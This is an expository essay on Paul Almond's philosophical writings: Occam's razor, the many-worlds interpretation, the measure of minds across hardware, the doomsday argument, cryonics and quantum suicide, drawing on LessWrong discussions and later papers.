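# Paul Almond's essays on anthropic reasoning, simulation, minds and machine intelligence

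## Who is Paul Almond, and how does he argue?

Paul Almond is a British independent writer of essays about minds, probability, simulated worlds, artificial intelligence and the existence of God. He published them on his own website and discussed them in 2009 and 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He had no university post. In the comments on *Taking Occam Seriously*, a LessWrong post by steven0461 (2009), he said that he had worked as a programmer and a computing teacher, and that he wrote everything "in a private capacity".

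On Reducing Suffering, the essayist Brian Tomasik keeps an index of Almond's website that lists 95 items. Thirty are about AI, including nineteen in a series called *An Attempt to Generalize AI*. Thirteen are about atheism. Seven form a series on minds and the physical things that run them, and another seven are about quantum suicide, a thought experiment about an observer who survives in only some quantum branches. Six are about Occam's razor and two are about decision theory, the study of how to choose. The rest include pieces on phishing and drugs policy, a podcast, and an interview with the philosopher John Searle.

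The website went offline in 2013. Tomasik disagrees with Almond on some points but calls several of the essays "ingeniously creative", and he links to copies in the Internet Archive, most of them from about 2012 or earlier. The archive missed a few essays. For instance, Tomasik's list of the Occam's razor essays stops at Part 6, although a LessWrong reader praised a Part 7. Almond's forum comments also survive, and in them he often summarizes arguments he made at length elsewhere.

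Almond came to LessWrong after steven0461 posted a link there on 29 May 2009 recommending his essays. He noticed the traffic in his site logs, followed it back, and began answering critics under the name PaulUK. In 2010 he changed his username to PaulAlmond so that people could tell who he was.

Responses to the essays were mixed and mostly brief. In the thread under steven0461's post, Shulman thanked Almond for "some nice work", and Will Newsome, the reader of Part 7, called it "great stuff". Vladimir Nesov asked what made the essays worth reading when so much other philosophy of mind was "clueless/useless". steven0461, who had admitted to not having tried to understand the AI theory, replied that Almond approached these topics through AI and computer science far more than most writers did, and that the essays, though long, were often insightful and carefully argued. The longer comments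 were nearly all objections, which Almond took well. When Tim Tyler found his essay on why space has three dimensions unconvincing, Almond said he no longer found it convincing either. He left old essays up as a record of what he had thought when he wrote them.

### What the razor counts

Nearly everything Almond wrote rests on his version of Occam's razor. The razor is usually stated as advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almond thought William of Occam's own wording was too vague to settle much, so he used a modern version that measures a theory's simplicity by its information content, the number of bits needed to state it in a given language. The fewer the bits, the simpler the theory. As *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) explains, such versions treat a theory as a computer program that outputs the observed data and nothing else, and prefer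 the shortest such program. The program's running time doesn't matter. A ten-line program that prints enough pages to fill a warehouse is simpler than a thousand-line program that prints one page.

For Almond, the razor limits what a theory has to assume as basic, not how much follows from those assumptions. In the thread under steven0461's post, he said that we should cut down what we accept as "intrinsically existing", and that his whole approach was to work with as few postulates as possible, even where this led to "conclusions I hardly find comfortable". This also explains his recurring dislike of cut-off points. If someone says that a mind stops existing beyond some degree of obscurity, the threshold is one more thing to postulate.

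One of Almond's arguments that short theories are more likely to be true is based on counting. A string of n bits can take 2^n forms, so n bits can state at most 2^n hypotheses. For 1,000 bits, Almond noted, the limit is 2^1,000, before excluding hypotheses that conflict with what we already know. There are therefore far fewer short hypotheses than long ones. A typical ten-bit hypothesis gets about a thousandth of whatever belief you assign to the ten-bit hypotheses as a group, while a typical thousand-bit hypothesis gets 1/2^1,000 of its group's share.

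The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than it seems to. It depends on the group having few hypotheses, and a small group can still consist of long ones. Any thousand long, ugly programs picked before looking at the data would each get the same thousandth of the group's share. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), finds several things wrong with attempts to prove the razor from information content. In a later notebook, *Occam's Razor* (2016), Shalizi doubts that our shared taste for simple theories has much to recommend it, and prefers an argument by the philosopher Kevin Kelly. Kelly argues that someone who starts with the simplest theory, and moves on only when forced, gets to the truth by a more direct route. This argument does not try to show that simple theories are more likely to be true.

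Almond set out a fuller argument in a LessWrong discussion called *justifying induction*. Induction means expecting past patterns to continue, and David Hume's problem is that the only evidence for it seems to be that it has worked so far. Almond starts from a reference class, meaning the set of possible worlds that ours might be. If we have no reason to favour one member, he says, we should treat each as equally likely. He includes in the class every formal description of a world, with its entire history, and then removes the ones that conflict with what we have seen. He refuses to build worlds out of pieces of space-time, or second by second, because either method assumes a particular physics or construction procedure.

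A description of a world can produce a regular pattern by listing every element separately, which takes a lot of information, or by using a short rule. Suppose the pattern has 1,000 binary elements and a 50-bit rule generates them all. Among very long random descriptions, one in 2^1,000 happens to list the right elements, while one in 2^50 contains the rule, so worlds with the rule outnumber worlds with the coincidence by 2^950 to one. A rule also keeps producing its pattern. Almond's own example is someone whose surroundings look like part of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that a very short formula generates. That person should conclude that the formula is probably part of the world's description and expect more of the same elsewhere.

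Almond's argument has a technical gap. Infinitely many finite descriptions cannot all have the same non-zero probability, because the total would exceed one. The usual fix is to treat descriptions as endless strings of bits and weight each rule by the fraction of strings that begin with it, so a k-bit rule gets a weight of 1/2^k. Almond's argument then becomes, more or less, the standard description-length version of the razor. Another participant in *justifying induction* raised a deeper objection to the opening post, that the notion of evidence may already presuppose induction. This is also relevant to Almond, because he needs to trust his records of the past before he can rule out the worlds that conflict with them.

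Almond acknowledged that the argument gives a reason to expect more order once you have seen some, but does not explain why there is any order in the first place. He wrote that reality as a whole could still be "a chaotic mess". He thought an anthropic argument might help there, meaning one based on the fact that observers can only find themselves where observers can exist. He also left open which coding system to use for the descriptions.

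### Many worlds, and God

Almond's favourite application of the razor is to quantum mechanics. Physicists describe a quantum system by a wavefunction, which changes over time according to a fixed equation. Some interpretations add a further process, collapse, that leaves only one outcome. The many-worlds interpretation keeps the equation without collapse, and holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality.

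Almond thought Occam's razor overwhelmingly favoured many worlds, because the extra worlds follow from the basic theory, while a collapse mechanism has to be added to it. People often object that so many worlds flagrantly breach the razor, and he found it odd that these critics accept enormous numbers of stars and galaxies. He pointed out that nobody proposes a contrived theory to get rid of the backs of objects when no one is looking at them. He also denied that a split creates anything, since the same wavefunction is just "sliced more thinly" into regions that have stopped interacting. When pressed about conservation of energy, Almond first said that each branch must have less energy than the world it split from. He then withdrew that as an over-generalisation, since only the total for the whole wavefunction has to stay constant.

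Others argue this way too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, makes the same complaint in *Decoherence is Simple*, and *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes the appeal to simple assumptions as the typical reply from many-worlds supporters. Bruce (2004) states a condition on this argument in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*. Many worlds wins if it can explain things without extra physical rules, but it loses its advantage if explaining the branches' unequal probabilities takes a new assumption, such as an added "depth" that some branches have more of. This matters more for Almond than for most, because he relies heavily on the idea that some branches count for more than others.

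Almond applied the same reasoning to religion. A God who exists necessarily and depends on nothing else is, in his terms, a complete mind that the theory has to assume. Human minds are complicated too, but evolution produces them from simple beginnings, so a theory need not assume them separately. A God with no underlying cause can't be explained this way. Other commenters imagined a prophet whose every checkable answer turns out true, including answers to problems that no known computer could solve in reasonable time. Almond said he would still ask whether some theory with less information could account for it all. He added that no number of true predictions would come close to making up for the information that such a God adds to a theory. That is too strong as a general rule, since enough evidence can outweigh any finite penalty for added information. His question about simpler theories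 is more defensible, because the prophet's answers would be equally good evidence for a very capable being that had evolved somewhere, and that theory assumes less.

### The search for a neutral language

All of this assumes that we can say how many bits a theory takes, but the number depends on the language. Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* repeats Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." That sentence is short because English has a word, "witch", for something that would take a great many bits to spell out.

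Programming languages reduce the problem but don't remove it. If two languages can each express every program, the lengths of a theory's shortest versions in the two differ by at most the length of a translator between them. But that translator can be any length. Someone could design a language in which a one-bit command stands for a complete God, or for crows that are black until next Tuesday and white afterwards.

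Almond attempted a solution in his essay *What is a Low Level Language*. steven0461 described the essay as an attack on the arbitrary choice of a universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that fixes the language. Almond explained in the same thread that he wanted a way to test two languages against each other, without reference to a third language, hardware or physics, to find out which is freer of "prejudice towards particular uses". That language would be closer to containing no information of its own.

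Tyler credited Almond with seeing that there was an issue, but found the essay long and repetitive and was not persuaded that a low-level language is the best one for Occam's razor. An anonymous commenter went further, saying that to programmers "low level" only means far from the way humans think. The commenter argued that Almond needed a language prejudiced against things that are complicated in reality, so that complex things have long descriptions, and that he would have to swap one prejudice for another to get it. Almond called the dispute over the term largely semantic and repeated that such a language was still needed.

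He was right about the term, but the rest of the objection still holds. Every language makes some things shorter to describe than others, and without that bias the razor would have no basis for preferring one thing to another. Comparing pairs may not produce a ranking either, unless something rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Almond later conceded that the essay probably had flaws, but still believed the coding problem could be solved "without too much trouble".

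The choice of language matters little in ordinary science. Two people who start with different languages will disagree by a fixed number of bits, and enough data will outweigh the difference. In a conversation about crows, every crow seen so far was black, and Almond considered two theories that fit this equally well. He preferred the one with less information, and a white crow would only have shown that the theory was not perfectly accurate. But he mostly used the razor on questions where data is scarce or will never be available: whether unseen branches exist, whether a God underlies everything, and what makes something a mind. The choice of language can decide the answer to these questions, so a neutral language would have helped him most there.

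### Measure

Almond then moves from weighing theories to weighing observers, which requires a few more terms. The substrate of a mind is the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or chips. An observer moment is a brief stretch of one observer's experience. Measure is the weight you give to a mind, or to one of its moments, when you work out how likely you are to be it.

Measure affects how likely you are to be in a situation but has no effect on how it feels from the inside. Suppose you could be in either of two situations, one with measure X and the other with a thousandth of X. In the thread under steven0461's post, Almond said you should consider the first a thousand times more likely. The idea is familiar from quantum mechanics, where branches differ in probability. In his series on minds, Almond extended it to anything that runs a mind, including brains and computers, and held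 that a mind has less measure the more information it takes to find it in the physical system.

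## Does the hardware a mind runs on change the odds of being that mind?

Almond argued that the hardware does change the odds, in a seven-part series that begins with a puzzle about copies. Suppose someone has copied your mind into software and proved to you that you are one of the copies. A billion identical simulations of you are each about to look in a box and see a red ball, and one other simulation is about to look in a box and see a blue ball. Each runs on its own computer, and you can't tell which kind you are until the boxes open. What colour should you expect to see?

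Almond's answer is red, because almost all the simulations you could be in have a red ball. The rival view counts identical copies once, which leaves two programs and a 50/50 chance. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a similar view in ethics, called Ignore-Copies, which holds that running a happy experience on a second computer adds no happiness, because there is no well-defined number of physical copies of an experience.

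In the thread under steven0461's post, Almond objected that counting identical copies as one makes the odds too sensitive to small differences. If one trivial detail were changed in each red-ball simulation so that no two matched, they would count as a billion different programs. The chance of red would rise from a half to near certainty, although nobody inside would have noticed anything. He also argued that a program has no clear physical boundary. Every physical system trivially simulates itself, so the room around a computer could count as part of the program, and no two rooms are alike. The circuits also differ. A switch might hold 11.964 volts on one machine and 11.985 volts on another, and both count as the same binary digit only under a preferred interpretation.

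Someone who counts identical copies only once could reply that experiences matter, not programs, so a voltage nobody feels changes nothing. That answers the examples of the rooms and the switches. But the odds change just as much if each simulation has a barely visible speck of dust in a different place.

The commenter loqi, who argued with Almond at length in steven0461's thread, objected for a different reason. loqi said that a mind has no geographical location and that only its implementations do. On this view, if computers A, B and C all run you, being in A and being in B aren't rival possibilities, so there is no probability to divide between them. Almond replied that the colours of the balls make the situations different, and that you might care a great deal if 90% of the machines running you were about to be switched off. loqi still expected to experience both colours. Zuboff (1990)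 held a much stronger version of this view, in which one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings, and there is only one person in all conscious life.

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines one copy of an uploaded mind in a blue room and two in a red room, none of which can see the colour. He suggests that "I" may best refer to all three together. He would still bet on red, because the shared decision then wins for two copies and loses for one. Someone could therefore agree with loqi about location and still bet on red.

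### Joined computers

Counting machines only works if we can say how many there are, and Almond's first essay challenges this by combining machines. In a simplified version, three computers run the red-ball simulation in step and a fourth runs the blue, so counting machines gives odds of three to one for red. Engineers then connect the three red-ball computers, wire to matching wire, one pair at a time. The signals already agree, so no connection changes the computation, but the result is a single machine with very thick wires.

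If that machine counts as one, the odds have dropped to 50-50, and it is hard to say which wire caused the drop. Almond concluded that the odds don't drop. In a line loqi quoted from the essay, he wrote that the more redundancy (spare hardware doing the same job) an implementation of you has, the more likely it is to be the one causing your experiences.

This conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the puzzle, because the odds might fall gradually from three to one down to even as the connections accumulate. But anyone who accepts this no longer counts minds in whole numbers and lets the physical layout affect the odds, which is most of what Almond wanted to show.

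### The wall that runs WordStar

So far there has been no dispute about which machines run the program. In Part 3 Almond takes up a problem made famous by Searle, who claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an old word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's steps. The commenter gjm pointed out on LessWrong that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a clearer and more rigorous version two years earlier. Putnam argued that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton, an abstract machine that steps through a limited set of states. *Computation implementation cognition* warns that if the right organization is enough for a mind, then a rock has one, and your brain has infinitely many besides yours.

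Tomasik shows how easily a gas can be interpreted as running a program. He takes a tiny computer whose full state can be described by five numbers, and five gas molecules at three successive moments. He then writes a table that matches each molecule's position at each moment to part of the computer's state. For example, one exact position of molecule 3 means that the third square of the computer's tape holds a 0. Under this interpretation, the gas has run the program. Almond thought that even a single electron could run it under a complicated enough interpretation. Tomasik isn't sure, because an implementation usually needs a separate physical state for each state of the computation.

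Almond (2009) offered novels as an analogy in *John Searle*, an interview with the philosopher. Most people would say that a Harry Potter story stored in encrypted form is still in the computer's memory. But someone could then claim that it is also in the atoms of a desk, very deeply encrypted. Searle liked the analogy. He thought we could deal with the wall itself by requiring a program to have the right causal relations. The serious problem, as he saw it, was that computation depends on an observer's interpretation and consciousness doesn't, so consciousness can't consist of computation.

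Almond accepted universal realizability, the claim that almost any object runs any program under some interpretation, but still linked minds to computation. He could do this because he considered all interpretations at once and asked how many yield a given mind, rather than letting an observer pick one.

Almond's main argument for treating this as a matter of degree is a thought experiment about a mind in a virtual world that encrypts itself in steps, each making it slightly harder to detect. He saw no step at which the mind could cease to exist, and nothing for it to notice along the way. He then combined this with the coloured balls, using one red-ball simulation and one blue-ball simulation, with the blue one encrypted a little more each time you ask what you will see. Ever ruling out blue entirely requires a cut-off, but if you just find blue less and less likely, you already agree with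 him that it is a matter of degree.

### Counting the ways to find a mind

Almond defines an algorithm detector as a program that reads a physical system and outputs an algorithm found in it. A mind's measure is the share of all possible detectors that find it, or something like it. In a passage that Reducing Suffering quotes, Almond says that when a short detector finds an algorithm, we should expect many others to find it too. When only very long detectors can find an algorithm, such detectors are rare.

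In a toy case, a detector of k bits has weight 2^-k, the chance that k coin tosses would spell it out. A mind that needs a 10-bit detector then has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a mind that needs a 30-bit detector has about one in a billion, so you are roughly a million times more likely to be the first. Copies are weighted the same way, so if each of the billion red-ball simulations took 30 more bits to find than the single blue-ball one, you should expect red and blue about equally. The weighting also applies to redundant hardware, because a detector can find the same mind in any of the duplicate parts.

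The commenter SilasBarta thought that all this overstated the wall's role in the computation. A PC's monitor and graphics card always translate its memory in the same way, but the table for the wall has to grow with every step. Eventually the table is doing the computing without any real help from the wall. SilasBarta proposed asking how much you can learn about the algorithm's results from the object, or whether the interpreter is longer than the algorithm it finds.

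Almond said he had believed something like this in the 1990s. He gave it up because a detector has to do some work to find any mind, including yours, and because he saw nothing special about the point where the detector becomes as long as the mind's program. He asked whether a mind that corresponds to a program of 10^21 bits would be conscious if a detector of 10^21 bits could find it, but vanish if the detector needed one more bit. SilasBarta answered that the extra bit only shows you wrote the detector one bit too long, and asked what Almond would think of a computer whose every answer he had to check by hand. Almond would want a refund for such a computer, but he would want it long before the detector reached 10^21 bits.

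Almond was right that a sudden disappearance would be arbitrary, but at that length, about 10^21 bits, a detector can contain the mind's program, ignore the object and print the program out. No object needs a detector much longer than that, so the encrypting mind's measure falls for a long time and then levels off. From there, a wall, an electron and an empty box all have the same measure. SilasBarta's suggestion about information gives a natural zero at this point, because the object's contribution has gradually fallen to nothing. Almond's objection to cut-offs doesn't work against that version, so he needs some other reason to count the tiny measure that remains.

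loqi asked a different question about measure: "More ways for who to find you?" If a mind encrypts itself and gives the key to a few friends, does it exist more for them? Almond's definition has a fair answer, since it covers every possible detector, whether or not anyone runs it, and a key is just more bits in the detector. But those bits have to be in some language. This is where the lack of a neutral language hurts him, because a change of language that shortens one detector by 20 bits wipes out the million-to-one advantage in the toy case. loqi was right that measure needs a frame of reference, though the frame is a language and not an observer.

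### Can we just rule the wall out?

Many philosophers would rather exclude the wall than give it a tiny weight. David Chalmers requires a physical system to behave as the program would under other conditions too, so a table that fits only one run doesn't qualify. Mallah (2014), in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, explains that this requirement isn't enough by itself, because a clock and a dial with enough positions can meet it for any program. The clock never repeats, so a table can assign each combination of clock and dial readings to whatever state the program would enter next.

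Chalmers therefore added that the state of a computation must have separate parts, each depending on a different region of space. Mallah's counterexample is a weighing scale. If each weight in a set is twice as heavy as the last, the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are on the scale. If someone then labels every position "prime" or "not prime", the scale appears to test for prime numbers, although the person choosing the labels did all the arithmetic. Mallah proposes that the physical variables behind each part must not reveal the current values of the other parts, and must reveal no more about the earlier values that produced the part than the part's own value does.

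None of this sets a maximum length for an interpretation, so Almond's 10^21-bit example is not an objection to it. The self-encrypting mind might be. If the encryption eventually violates one of Mallah's rules, then on a yes-or-no account the mind ends at that step, and Almond could ask what changed. He would also dislike the extra rules. Schweizer defends the unrestricted account because it "adds no substantive assumptions" to the mathematics of computation, a reason that would appeal strongly to Almond. But without those rules, Almond needs a weighting to make the wall harmless, which is also an assumption.

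### Simple computations and simulated philosophers

Tomasik reached nearly the same weighting from ethics. He wanted to know how much moral value a physical system p has, given that it runs different computations under different interpretations. For each interpretation i he takes the resulting computation c, multiplies its moral value V by a weight w, and adds up the results:

value of p = Σ V(c) × w(p, i, c), summed over all interpretations i

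One option is to make an interpretation's weight, w, proportional to 2^-K, where K is the length of the shortest program that carries out the interpretation. Chalmers treats reliability and correct behaviour under other inputs as requirements, but here they can raise the weight instead. Tomasik says that he read the details of Almond's paper only after writing most of his own, and that the two seem to have converged. The convergence wasn't wholly independent, since he also says Almond's general approach inspired the proposal.

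Tomasik saw a problem with the formula, because very simple computations might dominate the total. For example, any physical process implements a machine that only moves from one state to another, if you call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. Such computations are everywhere and have enormous weights. Tomasik says that their moral value may be small enough to keep them from dominating, or that we might have to accept that they matter most. He also tried scoring interpretations as scientists score theories, by how well they predict the physical details. With enough data, the laws of physics would then score higher than any interpretation of the process as a mind.

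The problem is milder when Almond compares red with blue, because the minds on both sides are equally complex. It is more serious if measure is also supposed to determine what kind of thing you should expect to be, since a human would then be an extremely rare exception among very simple computations. Almond could deny that simple computations have any experience, but he would then have to say where experience starts, and he distrusted thresholds.

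Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, applies similar arithmetic to a decision. A scientist scans your brain, starts a simulation of you in a simulated copy of your room, and lets the two of you argue by video about which is real, but neither can tell. Leaving through the red door brings a large reward if you are the original and death by torture if you are the simulation. Leaving through the blue door brings the original nothing and ends the simulation painlessly.

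Leuenberger compares the shortest programs that could generate your experience in each case. Both programs compute the history of the universe, find your mind in it, read off the mind's activity and derive the experience. In a brain, that activity is fairly close to the movement of electric charges. In the simulation, the program has to decode layers of software to find it, which takes more bits. A difference of 20 bits would make you about a million times more likely to be the original. Leuenberger thinks the real difference is much larger, and chooses the red door.

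That may exaggerate the margin. The universe that the program has already computed contains the simulator's source code and whatever tools its engineers use to display the virtual brain, so the program can point to these instead of spelling them out. Pointing takes bits too, so the biological brain may still be more likely, but the complexity of the software is a poor measure of how much more likely. Leuenberger concedes that the choice would be harder if the simulation ran on specialized brain-like hardware without complex software.

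### From minds to everything

Almond didn't want minds to be the only things that exist through interpretation, because he thought that would make him a weird kind of dualist. He raised the objection himself that if a wall contains a mind under some interpretation, it contains a cat or a chair under another. In 2010 he said that Part 4 of the series would answer his critics, and he hoped that Part 5 would extend his view of minds to the cosmos. In the index on Reducing Suffering, Part 4 is already titled *The Cosmological Many-Interpretations View*, and Parts 5 to 7 are *Cryptic Ontology*, *Further Justification* and *Convergence on the Mathematical Universe*.

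Almond had sketched the cosmology in steven0461's thread in 2009. He proposed that every interpretation of an object that an algorithm could make in principle exists as an object in its own right. Some algorithms need very little data to produce an object, or none, like the earlier detector that ignores the wall. So even if there were nothing except logic, algorithms with no input would still describe objects, and other algorithms could interpret those objects to produce more. Almond said that on this definition of physical existence, a physical reality has to exist.

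loqi asked whether any definition of physical existence wouldn't mandate a physical reality in the same way. It is a good question, because the definition is doing nearly all the work. Someone who thinks that a description of a cat is not a cat will reject it at once. Almond's support for it is indirect. He saw no principled place to stop between a brain and an interpretation of nothing, but SilasBarta's measure of information offers one, at the point where the object no longer helps.

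loqi also brought up *Permutation City*, a novel by Greg Egan. Its dust hypothesis says that the scattered pieces of a universe can fit together in other ways to make other universes. Almond agreed that his view was somewhat similar, but Egan needs a universe to scramble and Almond doesn't. He also thought that Egan's characters would lose a huge amount of measure, although they would feel no different afterwards. Measure gives Almond an answer to an obvious worry about dust. If every arrangement exists, some of them continue your present moment with nonsense, and you need a reason not to expect that next. Almond's reason would be that orderly continuations are easier to find.

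*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) also does not treat the external world as fundamental. It starts with self states, which are abstract patterns that fully describe an observer at one moment. You move from one self state to another at random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would predict, so regularities in your present state tend to continue. One candidate for calculating these probabilities is algorithmic probability, which adds up 2^-k for every k-bit program that outputs a pattern and so favours patterns with short descriptions. An external world with simple laws then appears as a good approximation.

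Müller's view is close to Almond's cosmology, but the two disagree about copies. Müller thinks you are the pattern that all your copies share, rather than one copy that doesn't know which it is. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that random fluctuations assemble, with false memories. Müller says you should expect ordinary life to go on even if there were something like 10^100 more of these than ordinary brains. On his view, shutting down a simulation also doesn't generally end the people in it. So the number of red-ball computers alone wouldn't settle what you should expect to see, and losing 90% of them need not worry you.

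## What can you infer from being early, or from having survived?

The coloured balls raise the question of which mind you are likely to be. You can also ask which moment of a life, or which point in human history, you should expect to find yourself in. The doomsday argument starts from the question about history. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Nick Bostrom uses 200 billion and 200 trillion as possible totals for the number of people a species will ever have. Suppose humanity will reach one of these totals, and you are among the first 200 billion humans. Suppose also that you can treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. You were then certain to be that early if the total is small, but had only a one in a thousand chance if it is large. Your early position is therefore evidence for the small total, which would mean an early end to the species.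 How worried you should be still depends on how likely each total seemed beforehand.

Almond applied the same reasoning to cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it works and gives you a very long life, nearly all your observer moments lie far in the future. He asked why, in that case, you are living through one of the earliest. He took no position, but he thought the argument needed an answer and said he could think of at least one.

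Suppose you give cryonics a 10% chance of bringing you an 80,000-year life, and otherwise expect to live for 80 years. If the present is equally likely to be any moment of your life, you are certain to find yourself in the first 80 years of the short life, but have only a one in a thousand chance of being that early in the long one. Multiplying each by its starting probability gives:

long life: 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001

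short life: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The long life's share of the total is about 0.01%. The argument has cut your chances by a factor of about 900 without using any facts about freezing or medicine.

### Is the present a random draw?

Other writers had already mocked the doomsday argument by applying it to a single life. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver said that if you number the minutes since you first heard of the argument, you should expect to die before you finish reading their article. Bostrom replies that the argument only shifts the probability you started with, and your chance of dying in the next half hour is tiny to begin with. His reply doesn't help much with cryonics, where a thousandfold shift is enough to make a 10% chance negligible.

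Bostrom also objects that the calculation leaves out other people. Suppose you are one of ten people and know that one of you will live for 80,000 years and the others for 80. More than 99% of the group's moments belong to the long-lived person, so before you check your age you should be almost certain that you are that person. Then you learn that you are in the first 80 years of your life. All ten people have equally many moments like that, so your chance of being the long-lived one drops to one in ten, which is what you would have said without this reasoning.

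But this reasoning requires knowing how many long and short lives there are, and nobody knows that for cryonics, because it may fail for everyone. If cryonics works for one person in ten, about 1% of all moments fall in the first 80 years of somebody's life, and if it works for no one, all of them do. Finding yourself in your first 80 years therefore lowers a 10% chance that it works to about 0.1%, which is higher than 0.01% but still a steep drop.

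A more general reply is to weight each hypothesis by the number of observer moments it contains. The long life contains a thousand times as many, so its odds rise by a factor of a thousand, and then your early position lowers them by the same factor, which returns you to 10%. The trouble is that someone who didn't know their own age could make only the first adjustment, so they would have to be 99% sure that cryonics works just because it would produce so many moments.

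You can also deny that the present is a random draw. Anyone who lives for 80,000 years has to live through the first 80. A mailing-list post called *against UD+ASSA, part 1* supports this with an argument about decisions. Its author imagines answering a question when a right answer will support the author's survivors financially, and "no" is right in nine times as many universes as "yes". The author would answer "no" however many copies of the author each universe contains, because the number of copies doesn't affect the outcomes that matter. A person deciding about cryonics could likewise ask how probable revival is, and ignore how unusual the present moment would be if it worked.

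I think this is the best of the replies, but it is awkward for Almond, because his argument about the coloured balls treats you as a draw from the minds you might be. He could say that the cases differ, since the simulated people don't know which simulation they are in, while you know how old you are. His theory of measure suggests another answer. If it took ten more bits to find a revived mind in its hardware, each future moment would have about a thousandth of the weight of a present one, and the 10% would fall only to about 5%. But that answer depends on the hardware, and more redundant hardware would make the problem worse.

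### Does survival prove many worlds?

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment about evidence in which an observer's survival depends on a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes. The observer either carries on as before or instantly ceases to exist. If there is only one world, the observer has an even chance of surviving each round. If many worlds is true, both outcomes happen, so there is always a branch with a survivor, no matter how many rounds there are. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) defends the idea that this amounts to a kind of immortality, but begins by stating that it is not an argument for suicide, and urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help.

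Many people have thought that repeated survival would at least prove many worlds to the survivor. If each round carries an even chance of death, the chance of surviving ten rounds is 1 in 1,024 if there is only one world, while many worlds guarantees that somebody will survive to see it. If that guarantee is the right probability to use, surviving ten rounds multiplies the odds in favour of many worlds by 1,024.

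Almond disagreed, although he accepted many worlds himself. He argued that your surprise should depend on the measure of the moment you find yourself in, so a low-measure moment should surprise you as much as if you had reached it by ordinary luck. After ten rounds, the survivors have a measure of 1/1,024 if there are many worlds, and the probability of surviving is 1/1,024 if there is only one. The two theories predict the survivor's situation equally well, so a survivor who started out 50% confident in many worlds should still be 50% confident.

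This also keeps the survivor in agreement with everyone else. A friend who watches all ten rounds has the same data but no special reason to favour many worlds, since most of the friend's branches contain no survivor. If survival proved many worlds to the survivor alone, the two could share everything they know and still disagree.

Almond added that a survivor might do better to suspect a trick. Suppose you initially thought there was a 1% chance that the setup was fake and could never harm anyone. You would be certain to survive ten rounds if it were fake, but would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance if it were real, so after surviving ten you should be about 91% sure that it is fake. After enough rounds, even very far-fetched explanations become more likely than the official one. He thought that repeated quantum suicide, if it worked at all, could threaten a person's mental health, because it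 would put them in a situation they couldn't rationally believe they were in.

### Should anyone expect to survive?

That argument starts from the fact that you survived and doesn't settle whether you should have expected to. Quantum immortality is the claim that you should, because you can never experience a branch that you aren't in. Almond also attacked this claim, in a 2011 essay that Turchin summarizes. Everyone agrees that an observer can die if there is only one world. But if there are many worlds, believers in quantum immortality don't count the same event as death, just because the observer survives in another branch. Almond thought it was illogical to switch between these two descriptions of death.

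Turchin replies that the answer depends on what makes you the same person over time. If your identity depends on your measure, then losing measure may amount to some chance of dying. If it depends only on information, the number of copies doesn't matter. Turchin points out that you are not on Mars now, and that this doesn't mean you are dead there. The comparison is fair only if the observer vanishes at the exact moment the branches split, so that nobody was ever alive in the other branch. Ordinary deaths take time, so after the split the doomed branch, unlike Mars, contains a living person with as good a claim to be you as the survivor has.

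Turchin also argues that shrinking measure need not matter, because some people's preferences don't depend on it and because timelines can merge as well as split, at least for simpler minds, which offsets some of the loss. But anyone who ignores measure must answer a harder version of Almond's cryonics question. An immortal has endlessly many moments at ages no human has ever reached, so why are you at an ordinary one? In a preprint of the paper, Turchin lists an argument from observed age among the objections to quantum immortality. People who weight moments by measure can easily answer that moments at extreme ages would have almost no weight, but that also gives them much less reason to look forward to those moments.

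Mark William O'Brien's 2025 preprint, *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, examines the consequences of an objection close to Almond's, made by the philosopher David Papineau. Papineau says that a survivor learns "I survived", not just "someone survived", and that many worlds makes "I survived" no more likely than any other theory does. O'Brien finds this tenable but thinks it has two unwelcome consequences. One is that the same reasoning would rule out a popular explanation of why the constants of physics permit life: that there are many universes and we could only be in a habitable one. Roger White, a critic of that explanation, says that it explains why some universe is habitable, but not why this one is. O'Brien argues that Papineau's and White's objections are either both right or both wrong.

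The second problem concerns personal identity. If a person is just a chain of linked experiences, then after the experiment "I" can only refer to the survivor, so you learn nothing from "I am the survivor." To learn something from it, you would have to have been one particular person all along, different from an exact duplicate in some way that no observation could reveal. Most of the people O'Brien is arguing with don't believe in such a difference.

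Almond can probably reject survival as proof and still keep the explanation of the constants, without any hidden facts about identity, because his objection counts moments and not persons. A survivor's moment is surprising because a random draw could easily have picked a moment before the first round or in a bystander's life. Lifeless universes contain no moments to draw, so finding yourself in a habitable one is no surprise if many universes exist. But he does need the random draw, and that brings back the cryonics argument.

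O'Brien distinguishes two questions you might ask beforehand about what to expect. The answer to "What will happen?" covers every branch, including those where you die. The answer to "Where will I find myself?" covers only the branches where you exist, just as wondering what home you could give a child concerns only futures in which you have a child. O'Brien thinks that people who accept the wavefunction and little else have no objective way to say which question should guide their choices.

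O'Brien still prefers the immortalist attitude, and uses a story to argue that it is easier to live with. Humanity has relied on a new kind of fusion reactor for many years when physicists discover that, according to their best theory, the reactors should destroy everyone within the next five minutes. I think the story counts against immortalism. Years of safe running are overwhelming evidence that the theory is wrong about the reactors, and Almond's rule lets people use that evidence. Immortalists would expect to find themselves alive whether or not the reactors were deadly, so they could never learn from experience that the reactors were safe.

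### Civilizations that gamble

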